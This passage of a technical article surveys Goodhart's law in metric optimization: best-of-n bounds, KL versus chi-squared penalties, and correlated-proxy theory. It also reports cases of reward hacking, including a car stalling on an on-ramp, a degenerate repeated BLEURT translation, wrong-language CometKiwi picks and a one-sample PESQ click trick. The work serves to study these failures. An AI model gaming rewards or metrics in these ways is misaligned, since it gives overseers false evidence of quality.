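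Best-of-n is about as strict as keeping the top 1/n of responses, so the published rule would forbid even best-of-three for a metric with a correlation of 0.9. Real metrics have much lower correlations among responses to the same input. Since selecting from 32 responses rarely did harm in Gui and colleagues' data, the errors of most reward models probably don't have such thick tails, at least within that range.

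### Benign, weak and strong cases

Independence is the least realistic of the four assumptions. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it. They first let quality and error be normal but correlated, with covariance $c$. For outputs that score above a high threshold $t$, expected quality is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid m>t] \approx \frac{\sigma_q^2+c}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2+2c}\;t$$

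when both quality and error average zero. The numerator is the covariance between quality and score. If it is positive, so is the correlation, and quality rises without limit as the threshold rises. When quality and error are jointly normal, then, a positive correlation really does guarantee that optimizing the metric moves quality in the right direction.

The correlation within the selected group still goes to zero in this case, whatever the value of $c$. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign", because the metric stops distinguishing among the selected outputs but the goal is reached anyway. They define four outcomes of ever stricter selection:

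| Outcome | What happens to quality | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Reaches its maximum, and the correlation among top scores stays positive | Quality has a thicker tail than error |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, although the correlation among top scores goes to zero | Normal quality and error |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Exponential error, quality with an upper limit |
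| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Thick-tailed error that is largest for the worst outputs |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" more loosely, for any case in which the correlation among top scores turns negative. This happens with independent power-law errors, even though quality falls back only to its average.

Quality can fall below average when the size of the error depends on the kind of output. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong example, low quality makes large errors more likely, so the worst outputs get the highest scores. This can happen without thick tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that best-of-n eventually fails with normally distributed scores too, if the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right answers.

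### Thick tails and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can completely fail to limit the damage from a metric's errors when the scores have a heavy tail, meaning one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In that case, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model.

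The proof shifts a small amount of probability to extreme scores. Suppose that the starting model's chance of scoring above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that it scores above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A second model scores above 1,000 once in a hundred outputs and otherwise behaves like the first. Its average score is more than 10 points higher, and its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.15 nats. A third model scores above 100,000 once in ten thousand outputs and otherwise behaves like the first. Its average score is also more than 10 points higher, but its KL divergence is only 0.0024 nats.

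If the extreme scores come from error, average quality hardly changes. The model would almost always behave as it did before training, but very occasionally produce a bizarre output with an enormous score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. With thinner tails, rare extreme scores can't raise the average much unless the model moves far from where it started. If the chance of scoring above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, raising the average by 10 points this way takes about 10 nats of KL divergence from the original model, however extreme those scores are.

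Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty lets quality rise without limit if quality has no upper limit, error and quality are independent, and both have light tails. Their theorem for heavy tails shows only that bad solutions exist. They think training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence, possibly with real gains in quality. A metric with a fixed range cannot give infinite scores, but its errors can still resemble a heavy-tailed distribution within that range.

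To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, Starling's scores looked roughly normal. So did the Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, while Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats. Doing so would raise the average score by only about 0.02.

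This is evidence against heavy tails, but two reward models are a small sample, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also states that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But it describes a newer attack, TOMPA, that searches for token sequences directly and finds nonsense with abnormally high rewards.

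Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of heavy tails by creating them. They trained a small language model with group relative policy optimization, using one reward model's scores for training and a stronger reward model to estimate true quality. In some runs they raised the absolute value of each training score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. This preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change any Spearman or Kendall coefficient or any best-of-n choice.

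With these stretched scores and a KL penalty, the stronger reward model's score first rose and then collapsed, while the training score generally kept rising. Rényi divergence penalizes large increases in the probability of particular outputs more heavily than KL does. When the researchers used it instead, the stronger reward model's score typically rose and leveled off. Two metrics with identical rank correlations can therefore produce very different results when used as training rewards. Human ratings would make this result more convincing, since the stronger reward model also makes errors.

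Heavy-tailed errors don't explain the over-optimization OpenAI observed, unless its reward models had heavier tails than the open ones. If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, quality should keep rising as the penalty weakens, according to Kwa and colleagues' positive result. They conclude that the errors probably weren't independent of quality, and that outputs with unusually large errors also tended to be worse.

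## What does a high correlation guarantee once optimization changes the outputs?

Optimizing a metric that correlates highly with quality can still ruin quality if the metric's largest errors fall on bad outputs, even if there are very few such outputs.

### A rare exploit

Suppose the quality of a model's outputs follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The metric's score equals the quality except on one output in 1,000. These exceptions have some feature that the metric wrongly rewards, so they score 6 although their quality is −3.

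Over all outputs, the correlation between score and quality is 0.96. A researcher who validates the metric on 500 random outputs has a 61% chance of drawing no exploits, in which case the metric looks perfect. A sample with one exploit still gives a correlation of about 0.92, and the metric orders 99.6% of the pairs in that sample correctly.

This is what best-of-n does with the metric:

| n | Chance of selecting an exploit | Average score | Average quality |
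|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.0 | −0.7 |

Best-of-n selection picks an exploit whenever the candidates include one, because an ordinary output scores above 6 only about once in a billion. Selection can make any output at most n times more likely, so exploits remain rare with ten candidates. Quality peaks around n = 70 and falls below that of unselected outputs a little above n = 700. The average score keeps rising, so a team that watched only the metric would not notice the decline.

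Reinforcement learning does worse in this example because, with a KL penalty, the size of the exploit's score matters and not just its rank. Average quality never gets above about 0.5, whatever the penalty weight $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the model produces an exploit 96% of the time. Producing one every time takes a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, less than the 10 nats that OpenAI could typically use before quality began to fall.

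### Extremal failures

A correlation coefficient describes one distribution of outputs, and optimization is meant to change that distribution. The correlation of 0.96 between score and quality is correct for the base distribution, where exploits are rare. Among the outputs that best-of-1,000 selects, the correlation is −0.97.

Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that recomputing the correlation on the optimized outputs is only a first check, because in their benign case the correlation disappears without any harm to quality.

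The example is a case of extremal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide into two kinds. In the first, "model insufficiency", the relation between an output's features and its quality is the same everywhere, but the metric simplifies it in a way that is accurate only near the data. A straight line, for example, can fit a gentle curve well over a short range and be far off outside it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses answer length as its example of causal Goodhart, but length can also lead to model insufficiency if a reward model trained on ordinary answers learns that longer is always better.

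The second kind of failure is a change in regime, where the relation changes beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, whose relation to height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. More varied data or a more flexible metric can help with the first kind, but even a perfect fit to data below a regime boundary doesn't show what happens above it. The rare exploit is closer to the second kind.

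*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the eventual fall in quality in its experiments mainly to extremal failures rather than to noise. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' conclusion about the same experiments.

*Embedded Agency* warns that a metric's breakdown can be invisible under weak optimization, so a cautious trial may not reveal it. In the example above, a pilot with ten candidates would reach an average quality of 1.49, compared with 1.54 for a perfect judge. That result would not show what happens at n = 1,000.

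*Embedded Agency* also describes quantilization, a milder alternative to maximizing that picks at random from the top fraction of the base distribution. In the example, picking from the top 1% gives an average quality of 2.1, slightly better than best-of-n achieves at any n. But the top 0.1% consists entirely of exploits, so a team still has to know how small a fraction it can use.

### Correlated proxies

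In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) turn this kind of failure into a definition. Their setting is reinforcement learning in general, where a "policy" is any rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy whose action is its response to a prompt. They start from a base policy and compare two rewards, the true one and a proxy, which here is the metric. The metric is an r-correlated proxy if

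$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{m-\bar m}{\sigma_m}\cdot\frac{q-\bar q}{\sigma_q}\right] = r > 0$$

where $m$ is the metric score, $q$ is true quality, and the averages and standard deviations are those of the base policy. This is Pearson's coefficient, computed on the base policy's own behavior. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy.

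Earlier definitions of a good proxy were too strict to be useful. One definition required a proxy that no optimizer could exploit, but only rescaled copies of the true reward met that requirement. Another assumed that the proxy's error never exceeds a fixed amount, but Laidlaw and colleagues found that realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. Their own definition allows such errors, provided the base policy rarely or never encounters those situations.

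Reward hacking begins later than over-optimization. In the rare-exploit example, over-optimization begins at around n = 70, where quality starts to fall, but reward hacking begins only above n = 700, where quality drops below that of the base model. A team that stopped at n = 500 would avoid reward hacking by this definition but would still lose much of the quality it had gained by n = 70.

For language models, the definition pools outputs across prompts, so even the source-only decoy from the translation contest would qualify as a correlated proxy. The calculations below concern candidates for a single input, so r means the correlation within that input.

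### A lower bound on quality

Laidlaw and colleagues then ask how much quality must improve, given r, when the metric improves by a certain amount. The answer depends on how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. They measure this with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right]-1$$

The divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of how many times more probable each output has become, minus 1. It is 0 if the policy hasn't changed, and 9 if the new policy keeps only a tenth of the base policy's outputs and makes each ten times as probable as before.

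If a quantity has a standard deviation of $s$ under the base policy, switching to the new policy changes its average by at most $s\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the base policy. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

The proof applies this limit to the difference between the metric and $r$ times quality, with both in units of their standard deviations. That difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. If $g$ is the gain in the metric and $\Delta$ the gain in quality, in the same units, then $g - r\Delta$ can be at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives the bound:

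$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Once r is known, computing the bound doesn't require measuring the quality of the new outputs, because the gain $g$ comes from the metric and $\chi^2$ comes from the two policies' probabilities. If the right-hand side is positive, quality has improved. But Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r between 0 and 1, there are problems where some policy improves both the metric and quality, yet no policy gets a positive bound.

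Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper version:

$$\Delta \;\ge\; r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

Splitting quality into two parts helps explain this guarantee. The first part is $r$ times the metric, which gains exactly $rg$. The second is the remainder, which is uncorrelated with the metric and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The metric's own gain accounts for $g^2$ of the chi-squared divergence. In the worst case, all the remaining divergence goes toward lowering the second part. Liu and colleagues construct a quality function for which this happens, so $r$, $g$ and $\chi^2$ alone can't support a stronger guarantee.

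### When the correlation is enough

If $\chi^2$ equals $g^2$, the second term disappears and quality improves by exactly $rg$, no matter how the metric's errors are distributed. This happens when the optimizer multiplies each output's probability by a factor that increases linearly with its score. The exploit's score of 6 then raises its probability only modestly.

Picking the better-scoring of two outputs has this property if scores are expressed as percentiles, which doesn't change which output wins. Without ties, it improves quality by

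$$\frac{1}{\sqrt 3}\,\rho\,\sigma_q \approx 0.58\,\rho\,\sigma_q$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between quality and the metric's percentile among candidates for the same input. For best-of-two, then, a positive correlation of this kind really is a guarantee of higher average quality.

InternLM2-7B's failure on code in Gui and colleagues' study already appeared with two candidates, so the reward model's percentiles must on average have been negatively correlated with correctness among programs written for the same prompt. The failure therefore wasn't a case of a good correlation breaking down under optimization.

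### How far the guarantee reaches

For larger n, the second term matters. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n as

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}$$

so the divergence grows roughly like n/2. If the metric's scores are normally distributed, its gain $g$ is the expected maximum of n draws, which grows much more slowly. These are the resulting gains, in standard deviations of quality:

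| n | Metric gain | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.9 | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.99 | Gain with random errors, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.3 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 15.3 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.86 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 31.3 | −0.10 | 1.60 | 2.11 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 499 | −6.72 | 0.09 | 2.92 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the guaranteed gain is largest at n = 8 and disappears by n = 64. With 0.99, it lasts until n is about 1,070. Few real metrics have a correlation close to either figure among candidates for the same input. At 0.45, the within-input correlation of the invented metric from earlier sections, best-of-two has a guaranteed gain of 0.14, but no gain is guaranteed from n = 5 onward. Google's selection from 128 translations would require a within-input correlation of about 0.95 to guarantee any gain.

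The last column of the table assumes independent, normally distributed errors. Under that assumption, quality rises by 2.1 standard deviations at n = 64 and a correlation of 0.9. In the worst case, quality falls slightly at the same n and correlation, so a researcher can't determine from the correlation which case applies.

In that worst case, quality rises with the score until about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, then falls. The outputs with the top 1.2% of scores are worse than average, and quality reaches its lowest point, −1.7, at scores of around 3. A validation set of 500 outputs would contain about six of these top-scoring outputs. A plot of human scores against metric scores might well show the decline, which can't be inferred from the correlation of 0.9 alone.

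This is a worst case, not a forecast. It requires a quality function that goes wrong in exactly the region this n favors, and the function that is worst for n = 64 isn't the worst for n = 8. Even the rare exploit, which I chose to be harmful, doesn't reach the limit.

At n = 100, the bound for that metric is 0.9 and the actual quality is 2.0. At n = 1,000, the bound is −1.2 and the actual quality is −0.7.

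For reinforcement learning, the guarantee disappears much sooner. If the metric is normally distributed, the highest-scoring model possible at a KL divergence of $K$ nats has a chi-squared divergence of $e^{2K}-1$. At a correlation of 0.9, the guaranteed gain peaks at about 0.53 after half a nat and falls to zero by 1.4 nats. At 10 nats, the chi-squared divergence is about 485 million, so the bound is useless.

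Both bounds also assume that the new policy produces only outputs the base policy could have produced; otherwise the chi-squared divergence is infinite. Liu and colleagues note that the correlation doesn't limit how bad any other outputs can be, because it is calculated without them. Best-of-n meets this assumption because it selects from the base policy's own outputs, but reinforcement learning can make outputs common that were so improbable under the base policy that no validation sample would have contained one.

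The r in these formulas is the correlation over the whole base distribution, but a researcher has only an estimate from a sample. In the rare-exploit example, 61% of samples give an estimate of exactly 1. The term $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is then zero, so the formula implies that the entire metric gain is real. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. In their experiments, they tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case result.

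### Low average error is not enough either

A learned reward model is usually trained to make its average error small. On the base distribution, this mostly amounts to having a high correlation with quality. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a metric's mean squared error is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the variance in quality, its correlation with quality is at least $1-\varepsilon$, but their theorem guarantees nothing beyond that correlation.

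A low average error on the base distribution doesn't imply low regret after optimization, where regret is the shortfall from what a perfect judge would have achieved with the same candidates. The rare-exploit metric is wrong by 9 points on one output in 1,000, so its mean squared error is only 0.081, or 8% of the variance in quality. Its regret is 0.05 standard deviations at n = 10 but 3.9 at n = 1,000.

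### Five experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five settings where they could compute both rewards:

- In a traffic simulator, the policy controls a few cars among human drivers. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is average speed.
- In a pandemic simulator, it sets the level of lockdown. The proxy leaves out the political cost.
- In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, it doses insulin. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
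- In chatbot training, it is a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion stands in for true quality.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered.

In all five, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward on the base policy's behavior. The researchers then optimized the proxy, with and without a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

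| | Base policy | No penalty | Best penalized runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the one it started from. In the traffic simulator, a car learned to stop on the on-ramp and stay there. Highway traffic no longer had to make room for merging cars, so average speed went up, but the cars stuck behind the stopped car never finished their commute. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the base policy's data contained no sign that stopping there would raise average speed.

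With a suitable penalty, optimizing the same proxies improved the true reward in all five settings, though the gains varied a lot. The glucose policy came close to the −43.4 that Laidlaw and colleagues got by training on the true reward, but the best pandemic policy was far from the −2.65 they got that way.

These figures are favorable because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a team with only the metric can't do. The chatbot result also measures quality with a second reward model, which the researchers didn't train on because they found that it could be hacked too.

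### Why chi-squared can restrain more than KL

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratios, while KL averages their logarithms. An output that becomes 1,000 times more probable adds 6.9 to the KL average and 1,000 to the chi-squared average, with each value weighted by how often the new model produces that output.

KL and chi-squared penalties differ most for rare outputs with extreme scores. In the earlier example of catastrophic Goodhart, the two altered models have KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0024 nats, but chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 10 million. The second model therefore gets a smaller KL penalty than the first but a much larger chi-squared penalty.

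For best-of-n, the gap between the KL and chi-squared divergences is smaller but still large. Going from 64 to 1,000 candidates raises the KL divergence from 3.2 to 5.9 nats and the chi-squared divergence from 31 to 499. These values come from formulas that assume no ties. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives numerical examples in which the true KL divergence levels off as n grows, while the value from the KL formula keeps rising.

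In the chatbot experiment, the best chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 16.94, slightly higher than the best KL penalty's 16.81. But the chi-squared penalty was much easier to set. Five of the nine chi-squared strengths that Laidlaw and colleagues tried beat the base model, compared with two of nine for KL. The chi-squared results were also more consistent. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' responses with the base model's, the five chi-squared runs won 52% to 54% of the time, while the KL runs ranged from 12% to 54% because one had collapsed into reward hacking.

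The best result in the pandemic simulator came from a KL penalty rather than a chi-squared one. Across the four simulators, the choice between the two mattered less than which probabilities the penalty compared. The usual method compares the optimized and base policies' choices in each situation, while Laidlaw and colleagues prefer to compare how often each policy ends up in each situation. In the diabetes simulator, giving slightly less insulin at every step barely changes the individual choices, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalties on individual choices failed to improve on the base policy there, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of that type can guarantee an improvement in general.

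The two comparisons are equivalent for a language model that writes a single response. They can differ once a model uses tools or holds a long conversation, because its earlier actions affect what it encounters later.

Comparing how often situations occur is harder because nobody can calculate those frequencies directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to estimate their ratios. Liu and colleagues later found that this network was trained too little, and that some of the resulting policies still entered situations the base policy never reached. Training it longer made such visits much rarer and improved the policies' worst-case results. Directly optimizing the sharper bound improved those results further.

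## What happened when translation, summarization and speech metrics were optimized?

In theory, optimizing a well-validated metric can have any effect from improving quality to ruining it. Since 2020, several research groups have optimized established metrics, asked people to judge the results, and found almost the full range of effects.

### Summaries chosen by ROUGE

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used Reddit posts to which the posters had added short summaries. A language model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote up to 2,048 summaries of each post. The researchers kept the one that scored highest on ROUGE, the word-overlap metric, or on one of three reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries. Labelers then judged the selected summaries.

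With ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller n and a much lower level than with any of the reward models. One reason is that ROUGE gives its highest score to an exact copy of the author's summary, so a perfectly optimized summary would only match the author's. Reward models don't have this ceiling. After the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained against one by reinforcement learning, labelers preferred its summaries to the authors' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the authors, the figure was 43%.

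ROUGE also became less informative as summaries improved. When the same imitation-trained model had written both summaries of a post, ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time, which corresponds to a within-input Kendall coefficient of about 0.14. For summaries by the model trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, the level of chance, while the reward models still agreed with labelers 62% of the time. Nobody had optimized those summaries for ROUGE, so the drop came from the change in model alone.

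The reward models were also biased toward long summaries, and the models trained with them learned to write longer ones. Length explained about a third of the largest trained model's lead over its imitation-trained counterpart. The rest of the lead seems real, but optimizing an earlier reward model much more strongly eventually made summaries worse.

### One metric or several

By 2022, translation researchers had metrics that agreed with human judgments much better than word-overlap metrics did. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of using such metrics to choose translations. For the human evaluation, they picked COMET and its reference-free version, COMET-QE, because these had the highest reported correlations with human judgments.

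They compared ordinary beam search, which looks for the translation the model considers most probable, with four ways of choosing among candidates:

- Best-of-200 by COMET-QE alone.
- Best-of-200 by a weighted mix of four reference-free metrics and the translation model's own probability. The researchers tuned the weights on separate data to maximize COMET.
- Minimum Bayes risk decoding with COMET, using 50 candidates.
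- A combination in which the weighted mix narrows down the candidates and minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the winner.

Annotators rated the translations from 1 to 5 in four test settings. In two of them, annotators also marked every error. These are the results from English to Russian, where a higher error score means fewer or less serious errors:

| | COMET | Human rating | Error score | Critical errors |
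|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.536 | 3.62 | 79.8 | 49 |
| COMET-QE alone | 0.621 | 3.25 | 76.3 | 80 |
| Weighted mix | 0.644 | 3.65 | 86.0 | 45 |
| Minimum Bayes risk | 0.624 | 3.66 | 83.7 | 40 |
| Mix, then minimum Bayes risk | 0.674 | 3.72 | 86.8 | 45 |

Choosing translations by COMET-QE alone gave almost the same COMET score as minimum Bayes risk decoding but twice as many critical errors. Anyone who looked only at COMET would have thought the two methods were about equally good.

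COMET rose in all 16 combinations of method and setting, while the human rating rose in 11. Using COMET-QE alone lowered the human rating in all four settings, though by only 0.01 in one. The weighted mix raised it in all four, but the gain was statistically significant only in the two settings with smaller translation models, which had more room to improve. From English to German with a large model, minimum Bayes risk decoding scored higher on COMET than the weighted mix, but its translations had more major errors than those from beam search.

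The weighted mix probably did better because a bad translation has to score well on several metrics at once, and not be too improbable under the translation model, to be selected. The experiment doesn't isolate either effect. Fernandes and colleagues also selected translations by BLEURT, another learned metric, and got higher BLEURT scores and lower BLEU scores, but no annotator rated those translations.

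### A thousand candidates

Three years later, selection by a single metric looked much better. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, used Qwen2.5 language models of five sizes to generate up to 1,024 translations of each source text. They picked the best with CometKiwi, a small reference-free metric from the COMET family. Four bilingual annotators then scored English–Japanese translations from 0 to 100, using 50 text segments for each model size:

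| Parameters | One random translation | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The human reference translations scored 73.5. The 14-billion-parameter model with selection slightly outscored the 72-billion-parameter model without it. By contrast, BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF, rose until n was about 16 to 32 and then declined slightly, averaged over six well-resourced language pairs. On these averages, no smaller model ever outscored a larger one by either metric.

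This is good evidence that heavy optimization of one metric can help, but the baseline was a single random translation, which is easy to beat because random sampling sometimes produces bad ones. Using a metric only to discard those would raise the average a lot, especially for weak models. Fernandes and colleagues compared their methods with beam search, which is harder to beat. We also can't tell from the human scores whether quality peaked before n reached 1,024, because nobody rated the translations at intermediate values.

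The same method failed for translation from English to Icelandic, a language the models wrote poorly. Scores on the learned metrics kept rising with n, but chrF++ fell substantially for every model except the largest. Tan and colleagues illustrate the failure with translations of a sentence about the oversight of jails. The single random translation was garbled Icelandic and scored 0.30 on CometKiwi. The best of 256 switched to Chinese halfway through and scored 0.41. The best of 1,024 was in Chinese except for its first word and scored 0.80.

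The Chinese text was a reasonable translation into the wrong language. CometKiwi's only inputs are the source text and the translation, so it has no information about which language the user wanted. Like the rare exploit in the previous section's example, such a translation would seldom have appeared among a small number of candidates. But scores also rose on the metrics that compared the output with an Icelandic reference, so they would not have revealed the problem.

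Tan and colleagues also reproduced *MT-R1-Zero*'s reinforcement learning for English–Chinese translation, using a larger version of CometKiwi as the reward. The trained 3-billion-parameter model scored below the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of that size on all five metrics they reported. The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than its ordinary counterpart on the three learned metrics but lower on BLEU (27.8 versus 35.2). Best-of-8 selection raised all five metrics at both sizes. The comparison is only suggestive because it includes no human ratings.

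### Training on BLEURT

BLEURT compares a translation with a reference and predicts the score a person would give. Two groups trained translation models to optimize it and reached very different conclusions.

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, translated into English from German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese. For each source sentence the model produced ten candidates. Training then increased the gap between the model's scores for the candidate BLEURT liked best and the one it liked least, using the loss

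$$\max\bigl(0,\; \alpha\,(R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{worst}}) - s_{\text{best}} + s_{\text{worst}}\bigr)$$

where $R$ is the BLEURT score, $s$ is the translation model's own score and $\alpha$ sets how large the gap should be. BLEURT rose in all four languages. BLEU fell in three of them, most of all from Japanese, where it went from 28.81 to 20.75.

Crowd workers compared the new translations with the original model's for German, Russian and Japanese. On coverage, or how much of the content was kept, the new translations won 23% of comparisons, lost 17% and tied the rest. Their coverage was also slightly better in each language separately. Adequacy, or faithfulness to the meaning, was nearly even at 24% to 22%, and each side won 21% of comparisons on fluency.

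So a fall of eight BLEU points didn't mean that translations had become much worse. But the evidence for an improvement is weak, because there were only about 150 comparisons and chance alone would produce a coverage gap that large about one time in four. The researchers also trained a model on a version of BLEU, which beat the original model by the same margin on coverage and by a larger one on adequacy, 26% to 16%. The workers mostly judged translations against the reference, as BLEURT does, so they could have shared some of its errors.

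Shu and colleagues also examined 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while BLEU had fallen. They considered 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained models on each of six metrics, translating both into and out of English. They used minimum risk training, which lowers the expected loss

$$\sum_{\hat y \in C(x)} P(\hat y \mid x)\,\Delta(\hat y, y)$$

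over a set $C(x)$ of 12 candidates for each source text $x$. Here $P$ is the model's probability for a candidate and $\Delta$ is larger when the metric gives that candidate a worse score against the reference $y$.

Most runs were stable, but the English-to-German run trained on BLEURT collapsed. BLEURT rose by 15% and BLEU fell to zero. The model had learned to translate many different sentences as the same garbled German hotel review, which praised the location and the helpful staff. For 3,003 test sentences, it produced this review 689 times and a copy that differed by one capital letter 386 times. The review scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was the single letter "a", and 0.83 for a wish for sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations.

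They propose two causes, the training data and the way some metrics work. The English–German corpus contains many similar hotel reviews, so the translation model could easily produce one. BLEURT's own training data came partly from such corpora, which may be why it doesn't penalize them. Some metrics also favor text that is easy to generate. BARTScore, for example, scores text by the probability a language model assigns it. Training a German-to-English model to optimize BARTScore produced long repetitions of "Mallorca!".

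The first explanation is incomplete, because Yan and colleagues used the same corpus to train from German to English, and BLEURT didn't cause a collapse there. In all three of their pairs into English, COMET and another learned metric rose along with BLEURT, which fits Shu and colleagues' more favorable result. BLEURT must therefore also have been easier to exploit in German than in English. The length of the runs supports this, since BLEURT scores peaked within 550 training steps into English but were still reaching new highs after 5,000 steps from English to German.

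Mixing the BLEURT objective with ordinary training, which rewards the model for reproducing the reference word by word, prevented the collapse. Training on BLEURT together with a second metric also worked. When that metric was COMET, the model stopped repeating itself and its COMET score rose by about 14.5%, slightly more than with training on COMET alone. Nobody rated these translations, so the evidence for better quality comes only from metrics.

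### A record score for speech

Speech enhancement removes noise from recordings. Its most popular metric, PESQ, predicts how listeners would rate a cleaned recording by comparing it with a noise-free original. PESQ became an international standard for testing telephone systems in 2001. The standards body has since withdrawn it in favor of POLQA, but researchers still use PESQ to rank enhancement models.

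de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained the same neural network in different ways. One version minimized the squared difference from the clean recording, and another, the "PESQetarian", maximized PESQ. On the standard test set they got these results, where higher is better for all three metrics:

| | PESQ | POLQA | Signal-to-distortion ratio (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
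| Noisy recording | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 |
| PESQetarian | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 |

The PESQetarian's PESQ score of 3.82 would have counted as the state of the art. But when ten audio experts rated ten clips from each version without knowing which was which, they liked the squared-error version best. They liked the PESQetarian, which had added high-pitched artifacts, even less than the noisy recording it was supposed to improve.

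The researchers then trained a third version to raise PESQ while making the signal as distorted as possible. It learned to add a loud click at the start of a recording, which raises the score. De Oliveira and colleagues tested the click alone by changing only the first of the many thousands of numbers in each noisy audio file to a fixed large value, typically 666. PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on the public leaderboard.

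The trick works because PESQ first adjusts the two recordings to the same loudness, which it estimates from their total power. One enormous value dominates that total, so the estimate is wrong for the rest of the recording and PESQ greatly underestimates the noise. The click itself isn't counted because the next step multiplies the first value by zero.

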